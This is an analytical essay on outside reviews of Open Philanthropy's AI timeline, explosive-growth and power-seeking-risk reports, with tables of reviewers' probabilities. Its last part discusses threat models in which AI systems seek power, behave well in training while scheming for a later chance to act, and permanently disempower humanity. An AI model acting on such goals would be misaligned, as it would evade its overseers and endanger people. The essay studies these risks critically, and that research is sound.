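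The folder eventually included several public reviews. Roodman's was dated April 2020 but stayed private until 2022. He was a colleague of Cotra's with long experience of statistical modelling, so he was well placed to judge the model's structure, but he was not independent of the foundation.

His main objection was to the way Cotra combined the anchors, by averaging their probability distributions. He called her approach "ecumenical" because it gave some weight to several frameworks that contradicted one another. He found this pragmatic and humble, but thought it threw information away, because in his view all the anchors are attempts to measure the same quantity. The Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their probability distributions and rescale the result so that it adds up to one.

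Averaging the anchors and multiplying them can give very different answers. Suppose the lifetime anchor is a bell curve centred on 10²⁷ operations and the evolution anchor is one centred on 10⁴¹, each with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, about the spread Cotra used. Their equally weighted average has two humps, one near each anchor, and an overall standard deviation of almost nine orders of magnitude. Their product has a single hump at 10³⁴, where neither anchor has much probability, and a standard deviation of three and a half orders of magnitude. Roodman himself thought it weird that the combined estimate could appear in the "no-man's-land" between two others. He explained that it falls at the value that is least unlikely given everything known.

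When the review became public, several readers replied that Roodman had misread the anchors, which they saw as rival hypotheses about what the first transformative model will be like. If feedback within minutes is enough to train that model, feedback over years is unnecessary, so they thought it made no sense to multiply the two distributions. They argued that the distributions should be averaged instead, because only one of the hypotheses can be true.

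The readers have the stronger formal argument. Cotra defined each weight as the probability that the true requirement is distributed roughly as that anchor predicts, which calls for an average. Multiplication also wrongly assumes that the measurements are independent. The lifetime, genome and neural network anchors all start from Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, so multiplying them would count the same evidence several times and make the result look far too certain.

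Roodman did not put much weight on the formula, however. He meant it mainly to encourage Cotra to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the frameworks, perhaps one that combined ideas from several. His own proposal was to model two levels of training at once. At the lower level, a single neural network learns its parameters, much as an animal learns while it grows up. At the upper level, AI researchers try out one design after another, much as evolution did, and each trial requires a complete training run at the lower level. The lifetime anchor then describes the compute needed for a single run and the evolution anchor the compute needed for the whole search, so the two are no longer competing estimates.

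This suggestion addresses a real weakness in Cotra's model, which counts the computation for one final training run and treats the search for a good design separately, as a steady trend in algorithms. Roodman's version also counts the computation used in the search, which depends on how much each trial requires. But it needs an estimate of how many designs researchers must try, and that may be no easier to guess than the weights.

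The review came three months before the date on Cotra's draft, early enough to affect it. The July version still uses a weighted sum of the distributions, so she either disagreed or chose not to rebuild the model. Readers could not tell which, because for two years they did not know anyone had raised the point.

### Lin's review and the rate of progress

Jennifer Lin wrote a longer critique in April 2022, well after the draft had reached its readers. It won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, and a forum post that November presented it as an "external review". When Lin shared it herself as *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022), she did not say whether the foundation had asked for it.

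The contest's judges summarised Lin's two main objections. She gave reasons to doubt that the neural network designs of 2022 would reach general intelligence at any size, and she questioned whether the evolution anchor was a safe upper limit. To repeat what evolution did, researchers would have to specify a range of designs that includes one capable of general intelligence and is small enough to search. Nobody knows how to do this, so even 10⁴¹ operations might be useless. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, which collects criticisms of that anchor, lists this as a reason to raise the estimate by an amount no one has quantified.

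A reader who replied to Lin called the critique important but disagreed with it. He understood her to put the probability at about 50% that the brain relies on some special design outside the reach of current methods, compared with Cotra's 10%. He thought even 5% was generous, and suggested that the disagreement reflected different intuitions.

The forecast depends heavily on whose intuition is right. If the weight on the possibility that none of the anchors is enough rises from 10% to 50%, and the other weights shrink in proportion, the model's probability of transformative AI falls from 47% to about 26% by 2050, and from 78% to about 43% by 2100. Cotra had said she could not see how anyone would defend 50%. Lin's review tried to defend something close to that, and it made the forecast look too early.

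Roodman did not challenge the assumed rate of algorithmic progress in the summary of his review, and neither did Lin in the objections the judges picked out. Yet Cotra had evidence that progress might be faster than she assumed. OpenAI had found that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had fallen 44-fold since 2012, halving about every 16 months. Christiano, drawing on Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six areas of computing, believed that halving times of 13 to 36 months were typical. Most of Cotra's assumptions were toward the slow end of that range, and her assumption for the lifetime anchor was slower still.

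Over ten years, training becomes ten times cheaper if its cost halves every three years, 32 times cheaper if it halves every two years, and about 180 times cheaper if it halves every 16 months. A reviewer could have asked why Cotra chose the slower rates without knowing any neuroscience. Critics on the forums did raise the question, and in 2022 she moved her median to an earlier date, about 2040.

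## 2021: economists review the explosive growth report

Economists could judge one consequence of Cotra's forecast without knowing anything about brains. She put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80%, and in places she used the term to mean AI that makes gross world product (the total value of what the world produces in a year) grow by 20–30% annually, roughly ten times the present rate. If economists have good reason to expect about 3% growth for the rest of the century, AI of that kind will not arrive in that time and her dates must be wrong.

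In his report on explosive growth, Davidson set out to learn whether economics gave a strong reason to dismiss the possibility of growth of at least 30% a year. At that rate, the world economy would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson (2021) pointed out that electrification took Britain and the United States about 70 years and would take seven at that pace. To defend Cotra's dates, he had to show only that economics gave no such reason, not that explosive growth was likely.

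### Three arguments for faster growth

In the estimates Roodman used for his growth model, gross world product first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% around 1400 and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. Several economists explain the acceleration by a feedback loop in which new ideas, such as better farming methods, let the world feed more people, and more people have more ideas.

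Ideas matter so much in these theories because any number of people can use the same one at once. A country that doubled its workers and machines could copy every factory and double its output. If it also doubled its level of technology, each factory would produce more, so output would more than double. Economists call this increasing returns. When workers, machines and technology all grow in response to higher output, increasing returns can make each round of growth faster than the last.

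The loop broke in the richer countries around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Since then new ideas have mostly made people richer, and income per head in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year. Davidson argued that AI able to replace workers would restore the loop, because people could spend the extra output on more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

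Some of the best evidence for the loop comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years. Their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. A perfect match among five regions has a 1 in 120 chance of happening by luck, but Davidson noted that Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate. He also acknowledged that most papers on very long-run growth favour a different explanation, in which growth rose once because of a single structural change around the Industrial Revolution.

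Ideas also seem to be getting harder to find, which might stop the loop from speeding up. Davidson used an estimate from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that each doubling of technology multiplies the research effort needed to keep it growing at the same rate by about 8.6. In one of Kremer's models, growth accelerates if population rises by more than this factor when technology doubles. If land accounts for a quarter of production, population rises 16-fold and growth speeds up. If land accounts for a third, the high end of Kremer's range, population rises only eightfold and growth slows slightly. Davidson's answer therefore works for plausible values, though only narrowly in a farming economy.

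Davidson's next argument drew on standard models of growth since 1900. These assume that extra machines are worth less and less while the number of workers stays the same, because machines such as laptops need people to use them. That limit would disappear if AI could do the work too. In one simple model, the economy's growth rate is the rate at which machines improve, multiplied by capital's share of income and divided by the remaining share. Capital now takes about 40%, so machines that improve by 2% a year produce growth of 1.3%. If AI took over all human work and left 10% for land and other fixed resources, growth would be 18%. That is still short of 30%, but in similar models growth keeps accelerating when AI also does the research.

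Partial automation has a much smaller effect on growth. In a version where machines replace only some workers, growth becomes explosive once capital's share passes 75% in both production and research. Davidson thought this was unlikely within a couple of decades but possible by 2100.

Even if none of these models can be trusted, an argument from ignorance remains. Growth has risen enormously in the past for reasons that nobody fully understands, and 120 steady years are too few to rule out another rise. This argument is hard to refute, but it can't establish whether the chance of another rise is 1% or 30%.

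### How Davidson reached a number

Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and gave it a probability of more than 10%. He found stagnation highly plausible too, since slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers. An appendix gives his central estimate for explosive growth as about 30%, where the summary has 25%, and he warned that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. The estimate combines four judgments:

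- a 45% chance that by 2080 AI can do anything a top remote worker can do;
- an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth;
- a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it;
- a 2% chance of explosive growth without such AI.

Multiplying the first three gives 27%, and the last adds about one point. Davidson gave Cotra's framework 70% of the weight in reaching the 45%, although he read it more cautiously than she did. His final number largely depends on her dates, so it cannot corroborate them. Whether economics rules those dates out is a separate question without this circularity.

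Davidson gave part of the remaining weight to his own report of March 2021, *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*, which relied on the history of other technologies. It estimated the chance of developing programs that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. His best guess was about 15% by 2080, with a range of 4% to 30%, and about 20% by 2100. Cotra's best guess for 2080 was 70%. If the March figure alone replaced the 45%, the chance of explosive growth would fall to about 11%, and if Cotra's alone replaced it, the chance would rise to about 43%. So Davidson's choice of weights did much to determine the answer, as Cotra's had in her own report.

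Experts on growth seemed to disagree strongly with Davidson. In a 2018 survey by Christensen and colleagues, economists nominated by their peers forecast average growth in world income per head to 2100. Their combined forecast was 2.1% a year with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so 30% growth would be about 25 standard deviations above the average. Davidson wrote in his main text that every expert saw at least a 90% chance of growth below 5%, but in his appendix he wrote only that nobody's 90% threshold exceeded 6%. He called the survey the most compelling evidence for the conventional view.

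He also had fair reasons to discount it. The experts rated their own expertise at about six out of ten. They saw growth data only for 1900 to 2000, and nobody asked them about AI or about outcomes with less than a 10% chance, so each could have given explosive growth a 9% chance without revealing it. But that is a reason to show economists the argument and ask them directly, which is roughly what the reviews did.

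### The reviewers and what they read

Davidson needed the help, since his degree, according to Lawfare's author profile *Tom Davidson*, is in physics and philosophy. In his acknowledgements, he thanked the academic economists Benjamin Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl and Chad Jones for comments. He also thanked six people for reviewing drafts in depth: the economists Anton Korinek, Jakub Growiec and Philip Trammell; Ben Garfinkel, who worked on AI governance; Carl Shulman, who studied the long-run future; and Davidson's colleague Roodman.

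Davidson published eight reviews with the reviewers' permission. They include one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom he doesn't name in the acknowledgements, but none by Chad Jones, Shulman or Roodman. Benjamin Jones, Vollrath, Gaggl and Aschenbrenner read the final version. The other four reviewers read earlier drafts, some of which Davidson later changed substantially, so some of their objections may not apply to the final version.

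Several reviewers had developed theory that the report uses. Growiec had proved that a wide class of growth models produces steady growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value. This supported Davidson's view that the steady growth since 1900 might not last. Trammell and Korinek had surveyed how AI could change growth in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. Davidson credited them with spotting a flaw in a leading model of automation, in which adding a new task can only reduce output. Garfinkel had questioned whether growth accelerated before the Industrial Revolution. Davidson's shorter analysis suggested that it had, and he listed the disagreement as something for others to investigate.

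Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, objected to using gross world product as the measure. National accounts count what people consume and invest, so an economy of AI systems could grow very fast without showing up in them. He imagined two trading islands, one of humans and one of AIs. The AIs' output nearly doubles every year, but the humans buy only a few of their services and pay more and more for energy, so human living standards rise modestly. Korinek considered this kind of outcome one of his central scenarios. If he is right, AI could transform the world even if gross world product grows at an ordinary rate. Davidson mentioned the possibility in a footnote but kept his original question.

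Korinek also warned against extrapolating trends that nobody understands. He wrote that someone extrapolating from the growth in the size of living things up to the dinosaurs would expect animals tall enough to grasp the moon. In notes inserted into the review, Davidson said he had made clear that every available growth model might omit something important. He had also taken up Korinek's suggestion to explain the theory through increasing returns in general rather than labour in particular. The review thus improved the draft, but Korinek admitted that he had not gone through the whole report in detail, so his approval is weak evidence that the derivations in the appendices are correct. The foundation had also asked him whether it was right to publish some version online, and he thought the report would be a useful contribution.

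Gaggl, who spent about seven hours on his review, was the most sympathetic of the economists who read the final version. He found Davidson's assessment quite reasonable but doubted that explosive growth would last. He took $4 billion a year, roughly the recent annual rise in Bill Gates's wealth, as a ceiling on what one person could consume. At 30% growth the average person would reach that ceiling in 46 years, and Gaggl wondered what further growth would then be for. He also asked why AI systems that produced all the new ideas would keep pursuing human goals.

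Vollrath was much more sceptical. The foundation asked him how likely explosive growth would be if AI could replace people in every task. Davidson's figure for roughly that case was 60%. Vollrath put it at about 0% for world output, though perhaps 20% for productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital. He agreed that AI systems doing research could speed up innovation, and considered this Davidson's best argument. But he thought people whose wages doubled every seven years might retire at 35 or work 15 hours a week, so that output hardly rose. He also expected spending to shift towards whatever AI improved least, just as households that can afford a dozen refrigerators buy one and spend the rest on holidays, surgery or classes.

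Davidson replied that world income per head was only about a sixth of the American level, so output could grow sixfold before rich people's spending habits limited growth. Vollrath called this a good counter-argument and conceded that his limits might not take effect for a century. He rejected Davidson's suggestion that everyone might eventually consume like a billionaire, because billionaires invest most of their income and spend much of the rest on things that take a lot of labour to make.

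Vollrath also thought the report treated accelerating growth as the default and left others to argue against it. He wrote that his daughter had tripled in weight in her first year and at that rate would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18. Davidson said he had not intended that framing and edited the abstract, but their larger disagreement remained in the published record. Cotra's definition of transformative AI required growth of 20–30%, so Vollrath's answer contradicted her dates as well as Davidson's probability.

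### The exchange with Benjamin Jones

Benjamin Jones, of Northwestern University, had written the main academic treatment of bottlenecks in AI-driven growth with Philippe Aghion and Chad Jones, and Davidson had responded to it at length. Benjamin Jones called the report balanced and "admirably clear", and said it engaged with a wide range of views. This praise is strong evidence that Davidson understood the economics and treated his opponents fairly, because he was arguing against Jones's own work. It does not support Davidson's conclusion, which Jones did not accept. Jones declined to give a probability of 30% growth, but thought it very unlikely and Davidson's estimate substantially too high.

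Jones first addressed Davidson's argument from history, which was that growth had once risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and so might rise tenfold again, to 30%. He replied that the ratio depends on the early growth rate, which is not known well. If that rate was 0.03%, growth rose a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would permit 300% growth. The difference, about three percentage points, is much more certain, and nothing in the record resembles the 27-point rise needed to reach 30%.

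Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive and said he would rely on it less. But he asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600, when growth had risen from 0.03% to 0.3%. The one who relied on differences between growth rates, not ratios, would have wrongly ruled out 3%. The example shows that the size of past increases does not limit future ones, but, as Davidson acknowledged, it doesn't make 30% growth probable.

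Jones then said that with such growth, income would double about every two and a half years and people would be 1,000 times richer after 25 years. The figure is closer to 700 (1.3 to the 25th power). American income is about 100 times what a person needs to survive, so Jones concluded that the world would have to repeat all of history's gains ten times in 25 years. The contrast is smaller in proportional terms. A hundredfold gain is between six and seven doublings and a thousandfold gain is ten, so the future gain would be about one and a half times the past one. Davidson objected for a different reason, that much early progress had supported a larger population instead of making people richer, and Jones accepted this.

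There would also be adjustment costs. Moving from horses to aeroplanes took new airports, suppliers and skills, and explosive growth would require a far bigger change, much faster. Airlines and pilots would try to block any technology that made them worthless. Jones added that most people live in countries that don't yet make full use of existing technology, often because of bad government.

Davidson suggested paths to growth that needed less rebuilding. Some people already consume $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about 100 times the world average, and everyone could reach that level in 18 years at 30% growth. AI could also supply expert medical advice, teaching or therapy without new infrastructure. Jones replied that this was a different theory, about poor countries catching up, and that Davidson had not explained how AI would fix corruption or insecure property rights. Davidson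 conceded that the research on AI and growth did not address governance. But he pointed out that skilled people who move to poor countries usually earn high salaries there, which suggests that a shortage of skill is part of the problem. He also agreed that political resistance could cause significant delay, but argued that a single region that allowed full automation would soon outgrow the rest.

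Jones put most weight on bottlenecks. When people get very good at producing something, its price falls and it shrinks as a share of the economy. Agriculture has gone from about half of the economy to a couple of per cent, even though an Illinois farmer with one combine harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018. Computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30% a year for decades without speeding up overall growth. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but more of them would not get anyone across town faster. Faster travel needs new inventions, which need experiments, and an AI that needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait for someone to build it.

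A task that AI doesn't speed up can severely limit total output. Suppose the economy consists of two equally important tasks, and total output is their harmonic mean, 2 ÷ (1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the amounts of each task done. If both are 1, output is 1. If AI raises a to 100 while b stays at 1, output rises to 1.98, and further increases in a can bring it close to 2 but no higher.

Jones said that unlimited AI productivity in half of all tasks would raise income by only 50%. The size of the gain depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily people accept more of one thing in place of another. Davidson used two-thirds, which he took to be the standard value, and got a fourfold gain. Jones did not give the value behind his figure, but in the same formula it would have to be about 0.37.

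| Elasticity of substitution | Output when half of all tasks become unlimited | Years of 30% growth this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 (implied by Jones's figure) | 1.5 times | 1.5 |
| 0.5 (the harmonic mean) | 2 times | 2.6 |
| 0.67 (Davidson's value) | 4 times | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 24 |

Even Davidson's fourfold gain is smaller than the growth he was forecasting. In the appendix where he estimated his probability, explosive growth had to last more than ten years, long enough for output to rise about 14-fold. To produce that much growth, AI would have to spread well beyond half of all tasks or create things people valued in new ways. Davidson suggested remote-controlled building robots and drugs that greatly extend life. With 90% of tasks automated, the same formula allows a tenfold gain at an elasticity of 0.5 and a hundredfold gain at two-thirds, so the argument depends heavily on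 the share of tasks AI doesn't automate.

By the end, the two were closer on how long fast growth might last. Jones said a limited period of 30% growth, "like a decade", seemed more plausible to him than the sustained growth he had assumed Davidson meant. Davidson agreed that bottlenecks would eventually slow an economy in which AI supplied only services, and that explosive growth became less plausible the longer it was supposed to last.

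The reviews did not settle how likely a bottleneck was to prevent explosive growth altogether. Davidson had put that probability at 25% after what he called "very little research". A reader who finds Jones persuasive and raises it to 90% gets an overall probability of explosive growth of about 5% instead of 30%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a later review of a dozen arguments on both sides, says that many bottleneck arguments lack numbers, and puts the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about 50%. Jones had suggested gathering better evidence by listing the goods and services people consume and finding out which are both essential to living standards and hardest to automate.

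## 2021 to 2023: reviewers and forecasters put numbers on the power-seeking AI argument

Cotra had asked when transformative AI might arrive, and Davidson how fast it could make the economy grow, but neither had estimated how dangerous it would be. Carlsmith, whose brain report had given Cotra her starting figure, took up that question in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated about a 5% chance that by 2070 people would permanently lose power to AI systems they had built. The foundation asked outsiders for their own estimates.

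### The six premises

Carlsmith was concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to foresee what they could do with power over people. He called them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. His argument has six premises, and he gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true.

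| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: by 2070, it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. High-impact failures: some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
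| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the first figure on his own sense of AI progress, expert opinion and the foundation's other investigations, including Cotra's. Any error in her dates could therefore carry over into his result.

The third premise relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable planner a reason to gain power, because power helps with almost everything. If that is right, even a small mistake in a system's goals could be dangerous. Carlsmith saw two main ways such a mistake could arise. First, developers may reward something that only resembles what they want, as when human judges rewarded an AI that merely appeared to grasp an object. Second, training selects systems for how they behave,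 which doesn't determine their goals. For example, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most men who could donate sperm don't.

Carlsmith doubted that anyone would deliberately release a system that was visibly out of control. To explain how people might still use a dangerous one, he imagined genetically engineered chimpanzees that are smarter than people. The chimpanzees would design vaccines or win elections for people in return for food and entertainment, but would take power if they saw a good chance. He thought some people would use them anyway, especially in a pandemic or if a rival was already using them.

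He expected smaller accidents to come first and thought they might lead to bans or better safeguards. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control, so he put the fifth premise at only 40%.

Carlsmith asked readers to hold these numbers very lightly. His low-end and high-end inputs gave results from about 0.1% to 40%, according to the summary his reviewers received, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also acknowledged that he and the friends and colleagues he most often discussed AI risk with were "heavily selected" for worrying about it. By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10%. He announced this in a short note but didn't update the six probabilities, so readers can't tell which of them had changed or whether a reviewer had persuaded him.

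### How the foundation collected the reviews

Carlsmith's friends mostly shared his worries, so he needed to hear from other people. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form that reviewers filled in, sets out how the foundation collected their views. Reviewers emailed their answers to Nick Beckstead, a senior colleague whom Carlsmith thanked for his guidance throughout the investigation. Beckstead could not be an independent editor because he had helped to shape the work under review. The foundation planned to share the answers with Carlsmith by default so that he could improve the next version, but reviewers could also send Beckstead private comments. They could email or call Carlsmith with questions as they read.

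The foundation gave reviewers a form that summarised Carlsmith's reasoning for each stage of the argument, and asked whether they found it persuasive. It also asked for a probability for each premise and for the conclusion, and used a bet to explain what the probabilities meant. People think an event is less than 10% likely if they would rather win $10,000 when a ten-sided die lands on a chosen face than when the event happens. At the end of the form, the foundation asked for permission to publish the answers, preferably with the reviewer's name. Carlsmith inserted replies into the published documents, often after individual paragraphs.

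Asking for probabilities helped readers see which premises Carlsmith's reviewers doubted, because each reviewer gave as many as seven. Benjamin Jones, by contrast, had declined to give Davidson a probability for 30% growth, so readers knew only that he thought Davidson's figure was much too high.

The reviewers had seen Carlsmith's own figures, in the report and on the form, before they gave theirs. Four gave exactly his 80% for incentives, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also reviewed Davidson's report, matched him on three of the six premises. The reviewers may have agreed with him, but people who are unsure of a number tend to stay close to one they have just read. Matching figures are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the reviewers had written theirs down before opening the report.

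### What the twelve reviewers answered

Twelve reviews are public, including Eli Lifland's, which the foundation added in 2022, and Ben Levinstein's, added in 2023. An academic economist declined to have a thirteenth published in this format. At least four of the twelve reviewers are philosophers (Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace). Two reviewers stayed anonymous: a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

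| Reviewer | 1. Timelines | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | none | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
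| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein (added 2023) | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
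| Lifland (added 2022) | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |

Soares's total comes from a shorter, three-premise version of the argument. The six figures in his row are quick guesses he made to check that total, and they multiply to about 69%.

The median of the twelve totals is just under 3%, fairly close to Carlsmith's 5%, with seven reviewers below his figure and five above. That closeness is a poor reason to trust his figure, because the highest total is nearly four million times the lowest. The foundation also didn't draw the reviewers at random from any group of experts, so a different dozen could easily have had a very different median.

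Two of Thorstad's answers account for most of that ratio. If he had given Carlsmith's 40% for both alignment difficulty and disempowerment, his total would have been about 0.7%, some 32,000 times higher. Without Thorstad and the anonymous computer scientist, the remaining totals still differ by a factor of about 190, enough to change what a funder should do.

The computer scientist's row is hard to interpret. They may have meant over 0.99% instead of over 99% in the first answer, and the last answer suggests they misread the sixth premise. Nobody seems to have cleared this up before publication.

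In Daniel Kokotajlo's row, the six figures multiply to about 44%, but he gave a total of 65%. The form asked about scenarios in which all six premises are true, so the two numbers should be equal. Changing one premise would not reconcile them. Even if he had been certain that alignment would be difficult, the product would have risen only to 58%. His total evidently didn't come from multiplying the six figures. He worried that the method gives answers that are too low, and he thought that people should defer at least a little to the most pessimistic people. Most of the other reviewers' totals are the products of their six figures, so nobody can tell whether they would have given the same answers if asked directly.

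### Would such systems seek power?

Ben Garfinkel thought premise 3 was the most important point of disagreement, and gave it a 15% probability. He accepted that most possible goals would reward seizing power. But developers don't choose goals at random, and he doubted that flawed goals would usually be flawed in this way.

He imagined an AI whose trainers punish anything close to violence and also punish it for using a certain fire exit. The training building has only one fire exit, so the AI never learns to avoid others. In a new building, it uses a fire exit it should have avoided but still harms nobody. It has misunderstood its instructions, but this hasn't made it more likely to seek power.

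Carlsmith called this a useful example and conceded that it might be better to ask whether a system will seek power without first asking whether its goals are slightly wrong. He agreed that training might produce a firm aversion to seizing power, and said this was one of his main sources of optimism. But he worried that a system could behave well in training because it was waiting for a better opportunity. The trainers would then be rewarding the scheming along with the good behaviour.

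Garfinkel also distrusted the word "objectives". He described a couch potato who makes plans and understands power but mostly plays video games. If engineers think of this person as a bundle of objectives, each pursued with extreme force, building one sounds like strapping thousands of rockets to an object so that their thrusts cancel out. Real couch potatoes don't seem to need such a delicate balance. Carlsmith answered that the hard part is building something as harmless as a couch potato but far better than people at science and strategy. He added that even a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. Still, he listed confusion about objectives among the most likely ways his argument could mislead, and granted that some excellent scientists are rather like couch potatoes.

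The exchange also revealed that Garfinkel and Carlsmith were using "planning" in different senses. Garfinkel meant improving a system's habits by running simulations, while Carlsmith meant choosing an action by predicting its effects. As a result, Garfinkel thought that a common type of neural network could not plan at all after training, and Carlsmith thought that it could. This difference in definition may explain some of the gap between their probabilities.

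Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, because a list of ways training might go wrong doesn't establish that it probably will. Carlsmith later conceded that the relevant part of his report listed challenges more than it argued directly for expecting such failures. He also admitted that he had not examined closely enough what an AI with limited power would gain or lose by trying to take more. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad went on to raise five challenges to recent attempts to prove mathematically that intelligent systems seek power. One of the models he criticised came from a 2015 paper that Soares co-wrote.

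These concessions matter because Thorstad's 0.1% for premise 3, alignment difficulty, is the lowest estimate anyone gave. The lack of an argument for the premise is a good reason to rate it well below Carlsmith's 40%, but a rating as low as 0.1% also requires strong evidence that developers can easily prevent the problem.

Wallace, best known as a philosopher of physics, objected to Carlsmith's underlying assumption that developers might train a very capable system without understanding or controlling its goals, as they do with current machine learning. He suspected that nobody would learn to build APS systems without also learning a great deal about how to give them motives, and he doubted that developers would do this through training data. He put the chance of such systems by 2070 at 10%, the lowest estimate of any reviewer. This is consistent with his objection, since having to understand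 motivation first would make the systems take longer to develop.

Garfinkel had raised the related possibility that people would assemble advanced AI from many separate parts. Carlsmith replied that engineers who don't know how to program basic mental skills by hand would probably also struggle to program complex combinations of them. Most of the thinking would still happen inside trained parts that nobody fully understood. This is a reason, against Wallace, to expect capability to advance faster than understanding, but only if trained systems keep improving without a new theory of how they work.

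### Would people regain control?

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, thought the main weakness came later in the argument. He expected many AI systems, companies and governments to keep a rogue system in check, as nations do with each other now. He noted that China has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and a huge army, and is probably seeking power, but has not taken over the world. Advanced AI also needs specialised computers, which a navy could blockade or a missile could destroy. He thought a catastrophe would require either one system suddenly becoming far more capable than the rest, or many systems deceiving people together for years.

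Carlsmith replied that humans took over the world from chimpanzees while competing fiercely with one another, and no single human did it alone. He argued that if nobody knows how to make APS systems safe, every developer's systems will be unsafe for the same reason, and the systems need not conspire. He regarded narrower AI tools and control over computers as a temporary fix at best. His reply is strong against the idea that competition alone protects people, but weaker against Aschenbrenner's point about early failures, since governments that had seen a serious failure would have both a reason and the physical means to shut other systems down.

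In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares had little hope of such a warning. He thought a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would be only slightly less capable than one able to kill everyone, so developers might pass from one to the other without noticing. He also expected governments to waste any warning they got. He predicted that after Covid-19, which had cost about $10 trillion, they would not even ban research on making viruses more dangerous.

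Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but noted that much smaller nuclear power accidents, such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, had provoked strong reactions. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and threats of war against countries that broke them. He also told Soares that he had been thinking of revising premise 5, because in a world that has already suffered a trillion-dollar failure, much else has probably gone wrong.

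### Does splitting a risk into steps make it look small?

Soares's other main criticism was that the number of premises had largely determined the result, a problem that people who write about AI risk call the *multiple stage fallacy*. A cautious person hesitates to give any premise a very high probability. If each premise gets about 50%, six premises yield a combined probability of about 1.6% and three yield 12.5%, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% lay between these two figures.

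The danger is greatest when the same unknown fact affects several premises. Suppose the alignment problem is equally likely to be hard or easy, and three things must all go wrong. Each has a 90% chance of going wrong if the problem is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each failure then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the true chance that all three happen is 36.5%, because the first failure is evidence that the problem is hard, which makes the others more likely. The correct figures to multiply are 50%, 82% and 89%. Carlsmith did ask for conditional probabilities like these, but estimating them requires people to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true and revise their other beliefs to match.

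Carlsmith had anticipated some of this in an appendix, where he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again reached about 5%. He also wrote versions that estimated the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which came to about 95%. Soares thought these versions didn't answer his objection, because catastrophe still required every premise to be true, so one false premise was enough for survival. He offered an argument in which survival instead required all three of its conditions, which were at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. A cautious person might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival.

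Carlsmith answered that some conclusions do require many things to happen, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning, and that multiplying probabilities is right in those cases. The argument should be divided where it naturally divides, and he thought that his needed at least three parts: advanced AI arrives, making it safe is hard, and people fail to do it. He also doubted that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem.

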